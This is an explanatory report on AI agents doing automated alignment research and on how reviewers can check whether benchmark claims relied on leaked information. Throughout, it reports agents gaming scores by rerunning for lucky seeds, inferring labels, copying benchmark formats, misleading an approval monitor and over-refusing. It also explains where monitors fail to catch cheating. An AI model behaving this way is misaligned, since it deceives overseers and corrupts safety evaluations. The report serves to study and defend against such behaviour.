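Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was still about double what the human-tuned methods achieved. The agents' second method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. It relied on the strong model's own guesses, which were much less accurate on coding. These scores are better evidence than the 0.97, since a method found on chat data can't have been built around the most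 common answer to a mathematics problem. They also show how much a method's value can depend on the dataset.

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but the detailed report identifies it as one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the chat data. The method corrects weak labels by combining them with the strong model's own preferences between two answers, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to help. The researchers suspect that they elicited the preferences poorly, because they tried only the simplest way of asking. One failed trial doesn't show that the agents' methods cannot work at that scale, but it is a reason not to treat 0.97 as a forecast for production.

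Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the mathematics and coding tasks. Disqualifying them protects the published ranking, but it relies on someone recognising each trick, including ones nobody foresaw.

### A stricter design

Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described a set-up that closes several of these gaps. Teams of five agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, such as deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken opinion) and compliance with jailbreaks. A team worked on one behaviour for up to 48 hours, and each proposed method went through six steps:

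1. The agent reads a briefing that names the benchmarks it will be scored on but shows no test examples.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method and the reasons for it. The system freezes this text before there are any results.
3. A monitor, which is another copy of Opus 4.8, reads the code and checks three prohibitions. The training data may not imitate the agent or any other leading model, it may not include benchmark data in any form, and no larger model may generate it.
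4. Another monitor compares the code with the paper. It rejects the method if the two differ materially or if the paper omits something that a reader would need to repeat the work.
5. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes. If it edits the approved code, it has to seek approval again, because the evaluator won't score unapproved code.
6. The evaluator tests the trained model and returns overall scores without showing any test example.

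The test data is on the same system but belongs to a separate user account, and the operating system prevents the agents from reading it. The agents also submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they can't infer labels by changing one answer and watching the score, as the earlier agents did.

Each team's score is the geometric mean, across three to five benchmarks, of the share of the gap to a perfect score that its method closes. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is 0. An agent therefore gains nothing from a method that works on only some of the benchmarks.

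Chen and colleagues also separated the data used to choose a method from the data used for the final test. The agents searched for methods using the benchmarks named in the briefing. The researchers then tested the leading methods on another benchmark, which the agents never saw, and chose the one that did best. They made the final comparison with Petri, a tool in which one AI invents conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour and an AI judge grades the result. Nobody used Petri scores to choose the methods reported in this comparison.

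The unseen benchmark is sometimes similar to the others. For power-seeking, it is a set of new games from a benchmark that the agents were already scored on, and for privacy, it covers a different regulation within the same benchmark. Because shortcuts kept working so easily on the shifted splits in the earlier study, Petri is the more convincing test for these two behaviours.

### What the stricter design achieved

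The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). On the unseen benchmark, the top method on each leaderboard beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. In the Petri conversations, the chosen methods beat it in almost every comparison, and the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times as large.

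Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours per idea, and received 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours. For each of these behaviours, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea. The researchers don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. They add that each of the agents' figures is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

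A further test suggests that the top of the leaderboard means less than it seems to. For two behaviours, the researchers ran Petri on methods from different points in the ranking, where lower scores are safer:

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
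| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came between the bottom and the middle. The differences between the middle and the top are small enough to be noise. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each behaviour, so they present the pattern as a question. But if the pattern holds generally, much of the agents' later effort improved the benchmark scores without making the models noticeably safer.

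After each run, another monitor searched the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, for signs of cheating, and Opus 4.8 reviewed whatever it flagged. This process confirmed attempts to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent reran the same method to try for a better score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent made training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approves proposals. Some attempts belong to more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, and none became a reported result.

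Agents in both studies picked the best seed. This was legitimate in the weak-to-strong study because scoring was unlimited, but the monitor's instructions in the August study list it as cheating. The stricter rule didn't end the practice, but it gave the researchers grounds to exclude those results.

### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, has seen similar behaviour in its own automated research. Its runs use four to six Claude agents, last about 16 hours and produce a couple of hundred submissions, each scored on a public leaderboard. Staff sometimes pause a copy of an agent's conversation and ask it what it is trying to do.

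In one run, the agents had to teach a model invented concepts without making it incoherent, and their scores rose steadily. The questioning showed that one agent had decided the hidden score was mostly noise within its best range of settings, and had submitted more than ten near-identical versions in a row, hoping for a lucky score. The researcher in charge knew the task well but had missed this, and had reported that all the agents did valuable work.

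In another run, agents had to write a blog post defending a set position, and an AI judge scored it. The judge was inconsistent and once gave the same text scores of 5.75 and 3.0. The agents soon noticed and began resubmitting identical drafts, so the post had barely changed after about 150 submissions. When the staff told them to stop and try something new, they made a slightly larger edit, saw no improvement and went back to resubmitting. The same thing happened when the staff repeated the run with a different Claude model. The staff suspect that ordering the agents to argue for one conclusion may have encouraged this, but the run still shows that a written instruction can achieve little when it conflicts with the score.

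In the most successful run, the agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so firmly that later training would not remove it. The scoring was broken, and their first attempts already reached the maximum. Since they could not raise their score any further, they designed harder tests for themselves and found a method that passed them. They did much the same when the staff repeated the run. Three case studies can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that trying to raise a score can cause some of the misconduct.

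### Which safeguard stops which leak

| Leak | Safeguard | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agents read labels or test questions | Keep them on another machine or under another user account | Agents may remember published questions or find them online |
| Agents infer labels from scores | Accept trained models instead of predictions, and return only totals | Repeated totals still show which changes suit the test |
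| Agents repeat a run until it scores well | Log every submission, and score the winner again on data that nobody used to choose it | The winner may still be a lucky choice, but its new score will be fair |
| Agents train on forbidden data | Have a monitor approve the code before it runs | Agents can rewrite benchmark questions to look like general examples |
| Agents explain a result after seeing it | Freeze a description first and check it against the code | Agents can invent a plausible reason in advance |
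| A method depends on the quirks of a benchmark | Search on several benchmarks and test on new ones | All the benchmarks may share a quirk |

Where organisers have a choice, removing an opportunity to break a rule is better than monitoring for its use. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which measures how often agents exploit flaws in their tasks, simple changes to the environment cut such exploits by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% of cases to 0.8%. The agents completed their tasks as often as before. Monitors are for rules that the environment cannot enforce, such as the ban on imitating a benchmark.

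### What a monitor cannot see

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning depends on the agent writing its intentions down. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating in the August study, because Opus 4.8's attempts still tend to appear in its reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found an explicit rationale in only 72% of exploits, so some agents already cheat without stating their intentions. The 2.4% therefore covers only the attempts the monitor found, and the true share could be higher. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

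Visible evidence doesn't help if the monitor doesn't treat it as a violation. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that was building detectors for attacks on computer networks. The agent called the grader 128 times to find the cut-offs that scored best on the hidden test. The program that did this was readable in the agent's workspace, but the automated judge marked the run as valid. An organiser can reduce this risk by listing forbidden uses of the score as well as forbidden data. The monitor should also have a complete record to read. The audit instructions in *Automating ML for Science* (2026) require the auditor to read the whole log, including actions that an agent later reversed, which the final code would not show.

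Neither file permissions nor a monitor can remove what an agent already knows. One agent in the August study planned to write questions that contained a user's mistaken belief, noted that a scored benchmark did this, and prepared to defend the idea as a general pattern. Its briefing contained no test questions, so it must have learned the format elsewhere, perhaps in training or from published papers. Most of the benchmarks are public, including many that the researchers kept hidden. A monitor can reject data that closely resembles a known benchmark, but it can't tell whether a more general idea came from understanding the problem or from remembering the test.

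Results can be misleading even when no agent breaks a rule. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that automated research could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone, because people judge many safety questions badly. Chen and colleagues reply that their setting is safer because a benchmark decides whether a method works, but their own experiments show that benchmark results can also be misleading.

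In one experiment, a team tried to protect a model against prompt injection while receiving scores from only one benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, the negative figure meaning that it made the model worse. The researchers then repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, with each team scored on a different benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks it had not seen was within 0.03 of zero.

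The jailbreak teams also found they could score well by making the model refuse more requests. On one benchmark, methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. Some of the rejected models answered as few as 6% of harmless requests. An agent can produce such a model without seeing any forbidden labels, so a monitor that enforces only the information rule would approve it.

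## Checking whether a reported success relied on forbidden information

A reviewer who receives a paper that claims to solve most of a stress-test benchmark usually sees only the paper and perhaps the code, even if the developers worked under a strict rule. A standard for judging such claims comes from the discussion under Shrivastava and colleagues' post of January 2026. One reader worried that developers would settle for the smallest fix that worked on the latest benchmarks, such as adding a few thousand training examples about the problem. A commenter replied that solving 90% of the problem would be a good reason to use a technique if four conditions held:

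- The benchmarks are reasonably similar to the real situation.
- They include new ones built by other people.
- The technique doesn't seem to exploit a gap between benchmark and reality.
- Solving 90% of the problem is enough to help.

### What the 90% standard requires

The share of the gap recovered is a natural way to measure "90% of the problem", but it depends on a sound baseline and ceiling. In one of the datasets that Wen and colleagues used for their label-free method, the task is to tell which of two blog posts a man wrote. They reported an accuracy of about 65% for the untrained model and 80% for a ceiling that used many true labels. Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% and 78% for the same two. A method with 75% accuracy would recover two-thirds of the gap by the first pair of figures and none of it by the second. The prompts may explain part of the difference. The original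 ones ended in a stray space, which makes a Llama model more likely to continue with a number than a word.

A reviewer should also ask what share of the gap the method recovers on each benchmark. A method that recovers all of it on three benchmarks and 60% on a fourth averages 90%, but the fourth may be the one that resembles the user's problem.

Whether a 90% reduction is useful depends on the harm. Cutting a model's flattering replies from 100 in 1,000 to 10 in 1,000 is a clear improvement, but blocking nine out of ten attempts to delete a company's backups is not much use if the tenth succeeds.

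The commenter's other conditions rely on impressions. The benchmarks should have "felt reasonably analogous", and the technique should not "feel like" it exploits a gap. People who like a result will tend to feel that it passes. The five checks below replace some of these impressions with evidence, starting with one that needs only documents and ending with one that needs a new benchmark.

### Trace every input and every choice

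The reviewer lists every input to the method, including data, labels, prompts and reference models, and every choice that affected the score, such as the layer or the cut-off. She then asks where each item came from and whether a user would have it in deployment.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, provide a list of places to look. They studied scientific papers that use machine learning for prediction and found eight types of leakage, meaning ways in which a model gets information that makes its test score too high. Each could occur in a test of a lie detector on the lantern model:

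| Type of leakage | How it could happen with the lantern model |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Developers train and score the probe on the same 1,000 answers |
| Processing training and test data together | They adjust activations using an average that includes the test answers |
| Selecting features on training and test data together | They choose the layer that best separates the test lies |
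| Duplicates | The same question appears in the training and test data |
| Illegitimate features | The detector searches the prompt for "lantern" |
| Leakage from the future | The detector consults a model trained after the answers appeared online |
| Training and test examples that aren't independent | Both come from the same lying model, although the claim is about new models |
| Biased sampling of test cases | The builder leaves out answers whose honesty is doubtful |

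The use of illegitimate features is the type of data leakage closest to what an information rule forbids. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. They do not divide this type further, because deciding which features are legitimate requires knowledge of the particular problem.

A reviewer making this check should ask for the code, because reading the paper is not enough. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars, all of which had separate test data and published their full code and data. Four claimed that complex machine-learning models clearly beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Those four had leakage that was not visible in the text, and the researchers found no errors in the other eight. After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic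 regression in three of the four papers, and in the fourth their lead in AUROC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. Reviewers should therefore look hardest at the most impressive results.

### Remove one permission at a time

Tracing shows which facts a method used but not how much they mattered. To find out, the reviewer asks the developers to rerun the method without each doubtful fact.

Suppose a team develops a lie detector on models whose trigger is in the question they are answering. In the test models, the trigger is in an earlier message. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a method is developed on and the data it is applied to. The team knew what kind of shift to expect, so its detector deletes earlier messages and checks whether the answer changes. A user wouldn't know where to look. When the team reruns the work without this fact, the results are:

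| Version | AUROC | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, which asks the model whether it lied | 0.60 | 0% |
| Method under the strict rule | 0.66 | (0.66 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 20% |
| Method whose developers knew the kind of shift | 0.81 | (0.81 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 70% |
| Ceiling, trained on the true labels | 0.90 | 100% |

The paper could truthfully say that the method recovers 70% of the gap. But of the 0.21 that it gained over the baseline, 0.15 came from one fact. A fair abstract would give all four scores:

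> If developers don't know where the trigger appears, our detector has an AUROC of 0.66, which closes 20% of the gap between the baseline (0.60) and a probe trained on the true labels (0.90). If they know that the trigger is in an earlier message, the AUROC rises to 0.81, which closes 70% of the gap.

The higher figure belongs in the abstract because some users may know the fact. For example, a company might have found the trigger's position while investigating an attack.

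The developers can't forget where the trigger is, so somebody else has to redo the affected choices using only the description of the deployment. This could be a colleague who has not seen the benchmark, or an AI agent whose training ended before the benchmark appeared. If nobody suitable is available, the developers can report the median score over all reasonable designs.

Removing facts one at a time can also miss facts that substitute for each other. Suppose the team also knew that the test models lie only in long conversations. Either fact might lead it to check the earlier messages, so removing only one would leave the score at 0.81, and a reviewer might conclude that neither mattered. Removing all the doubtful facts together and then restoring each one alone solves this problem. With five facts, the single removals and restorations take 12 runs, including the full and strict versions,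 whereas testing every combination would take 32.

How much a permission matters can vary between datasets. Shrivastava and colleagues tested how much it matters that the examples in a prompt have correct labels. On a dataset about which of two chat replies is better, using one example with a random label scored less than one percentage point below using examples with true labels. On school mathematics, accuracy was about 61% with random labels and about 68% with true labels. A team that tested only chat replies would have concluded that correct labels hardly matter.

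On a test with 100 lies and 100 honest answers, a gain from 0.60 to 0.66 could easily be luck, so the "20%" might really be zero. Kapoor and Narayanan found that nine of the 12 civil-war papers had no significance test or measure of uncertainty for their comparisons. One of the papers had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test data, and its AUROC of 0.85 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95, which covers nearly the whole range from weak to excellent. In AI, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, found that only 16% used statistical tests in their comparisons.

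### Change the feature that may have leaked

If the reviewer suspects that a fact influenced the design but can't prove it, she can ask for a version of the benchmark in which the fact is no longer true. If the developers may have known the trigger, the new version uses a different one. If they may have known that half the answers are lies, the unlabelled training data in the new version contains 5% lies or none. In the example above, the trigger could move to an attached document. If the detector's AUROC then falls from 0.81 to 0.62, the detector probably relied on information about where the trigger was.

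The change can also be to how the builder planted the flaw. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues compared ways to bring out abilities that models had learned to hide. With ordinary password locks, many methods recovered hidden knowledge on a multiple-choice test about hazardous subjects. The researchers also tested models protected by circuit breaking, training that disrupts a model's internal activations when it is about to use the hidden ability. On programming problems, only further training on the task and training the model not to refuse requests brought out the hidden ability in these models. Researchers who tested only ordinary password locks would have overrated the other methods.

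A method's score can fall because the new version is harder, even if the method didn't rely on a leak. Suppose the detector drops from 0.81 to 0.70, while the baseline drops from 0.60 to 0.55 and the ceiling from 0.90 to 0.75. The detector now recovers (0.70 − 0.55) / (0.75 − 0.55) = 75% of the gap between baseline and ceiling, up from 70%. The developers therefore need to rerun the baseline and ceiling on every new version.

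A new version can also introduce a new distraction. On Canavan and colleagues' mixture of mathematics and political opinions, some methods just learned to tell the two subjects apart. They scored poorly partly because the subjects were so different, and they might not have failed in the same way on a subtler mixture.

A method that keeps its score on a shifted test may still depend on something the shift didn't change. For example, some of the agents' shortcuts still worked on Anthropic's shifted test splits.

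### Include cases where nothing is wrong

A method designed by people who know that a flaw exists may report a flaw in every model, so the reviewer should ask for results on models with no planted flaw. If a lie detector is tested on a model that tells no lies, its AUROC can't be calculated, because there are no lies to compare with the honest answers. The developers should instead report the share of honest answers that the detector flags at a cut-off they fixed beforehand.

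The harmless cases must include difficult ones. Kapoor and Narayanan describe research on diagnosing autism that left out borderline patients, who are often the hardest to classify, so the results were probably too optimistic. For a lie detector, the equivalent cases include honest mistakes, fiction a user asked for, and true statements that sound unlikely. If a benchmark contains only plain falsehoods and plain facts, the detector's false alarm rate will look lower than it would be in use.

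Methods that remove flaws need harmless cases too, to expose damage such as the excessive refusals in the August study of automated research.

### Use a benchmark that other people built later

One check is to test the method on a benchmark built after the method was finished, because the developers cannot have tuned it to that benchmark. The developers publish the method with its settings and cut-off, and then somebody else builds the test. If the developers adjust anything after seeing the results, they need another new test.

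Contests already work in a similar way. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that impartial outsiders create the data for a contest and keep the test set from participants until the end, whereas most scientists can see the whole dataset while they build their models. They recommend that scientists use secret test sets and public leaderboards where possible, but note that this can lead a whole field to pursue a single score.

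Results on familiar and unfamiliar tests can differ greatly. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu had AI agents write software that searches text for patterns. The agents could easily get high scores on a well-known set of speed tests without making the software fast in general. When Luu told the agent that separate, hidden tests would decide the result, its software did better on those tests but was still about 2.4 times slower than the fastest general-purpose pattern-search program.

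"Built by others" should require more than a different team. If a second team fine-tunes the same base model with the same code and changes only the trigger, its benchmark tests little that is new. The reviewer should ask whether the builders planted the flaw in a different way and whether they had seen the method. Builders who have seen it may design a test to defeat it, which is useful but doesn't measure how well the method works on ordinary cases.

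A reviewer with a three-week deadline doesn't have time to commission a new benchmark, but she can ask for a score on one released after the method was finished, or require the paper to say that the method hasn't been tested this way.

### Forms for reporting this information

Reviewers would have less to reconstruct if authors answered these questions in a standard form. Kapoor and Narayanan proposed a "model info sheet", in which authors have to argue three things:

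- The test data had no influence on training, processing or selection.
- Every feature the model uses is legitimate.
- The test data comes from the population that the scientific claim is about.

Most papers in the fields the researchers studied made none of these arguments, although some partly addressed the one about test data. The researchers say the sheets would have revealed the leakage in all four civil-war papers, but they already knew about the errors when they made that judgement. A team that doesn't realise its data leaks may fill in the sheet incorrectly.

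The researchers acknowledge that nobody can verify a sheet without the code and data, that a wrong answer may falsely reassure reviewers, and that people with little expertise may miss subtle leaks. They still think a precise false statement is easier to challenge than saying nothing. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023) calls the sheets a promising, low-effort solution for many types of leakage.

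The idea later grew into broader guidelines. Lyon (2024), in *Science has AI problem group says they can fix it*, reports that 19 researchers led by Narayanan and Kapoor agreed on 32 best practices for machine learning in science. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues turned the advice into a checklist called REFORMS, with instructions for each item. The number of papers known to be affected by leakage also grew, from 294 in 17 fields in Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, to 648 in 30 fields by May 2024 on Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. People were finding more leaks, but we can't tell from these counts whether the forms prevent them.

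For AI safety, the most detailed form is in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 210 safety benchmarks and turns its ten recommendations into a checklist of 37 items. Several items help with the checks above. Under these, benchmark builders should state what they assume about deployment, look for test questions in models' training data, report how much scores vary between prompts and random seeds, and record the exact version of every component. Yu and colleagues applied the checklist to AIR 2024, which tests whether models refuse requests that laws or company policies prohibit. The benchmark fully met seven items, partly met 15 and failed 15.

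Yu and colleagues also recommend combining benchmark results with how often a problem occurs in real use. On AIR 2024, GPT-4o refused about half of the requests for sexual content and a similar share of those involving violence or extremism. But in a large collection of real conversations, 5.93% contained sexual content and only 0.79% contained violence or extremism. Multiplying these figures by the share of requests that the model didn't refuse gives about 3.0% and 0.4%, so similar refusal rates imply very different amounts of exposure. The researchers present this as a rough illustration, since the conversations may not be typical. A claim to have solved 90% of a problem should also be weighed against real use, because the remaining 10% may be the cases that users meet most often.

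None of the 37 items asks what a tested method, or its developers, may know. This is probably because most safety benchmarks grade finished models and only some compare methods for finding or fixing flaws. For a benchmark of methods, the form needs five more questions:

1. Which user does the benchmark stand for, and what would that user know?
2. What did the developers know about the benchmark when they made each choice?
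3. What are the scores of the baseline, the method under the strict rule, the method with each extra fact, and the ceiling?
4. How often does the method raise a false alarm when nothing is wrong?
5. How did the finished method do on a benchmark that other people built later?

### What each check misses

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Trace inputs and choices | Labels, triggers and settings without a legitimate source | Knowledge that nobody wrote down |
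| Remove one permission at a time | How much each listed fact added | Facts that nobody thought to list |
| Change the leaked feature | Reliance on the feature that changed | Reliance on anything that stayed the same |
| Include cases where nothing is wrong | False alarms, and methods that assume a flaw | Real flaws that the method overlooks |
| Use a later benchmark by other people | Tuning to one particular benchmark | Shortcuts that work on every benchmark |

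A shortcut that works on every benchmark can pass all five checks. Suppose every team plants lies by fine-tuning a model on false answers, and this training makes the model give those answers with unusually high confidence. A detector that measures confidence would then work well. Its developers used no forbidden fact, so tracing finds nothing and there is no permission to remove. The detector still works when the trigger changes, because the training has the same effect with any trigger. It rarely flags sound models, because nobody trained them to give false answers. It also does well on the next team's benchmark, because that team plants lies in the same way.

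If a model that learned to lie on its own gives its false answers hesitantly, the detector will miss them. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed. If an AI breaks the law in ways people wouldn't notice, nobody can label the real cases to check the detector, and the detector's weakness may stay hidden until it causes a catastrophe.
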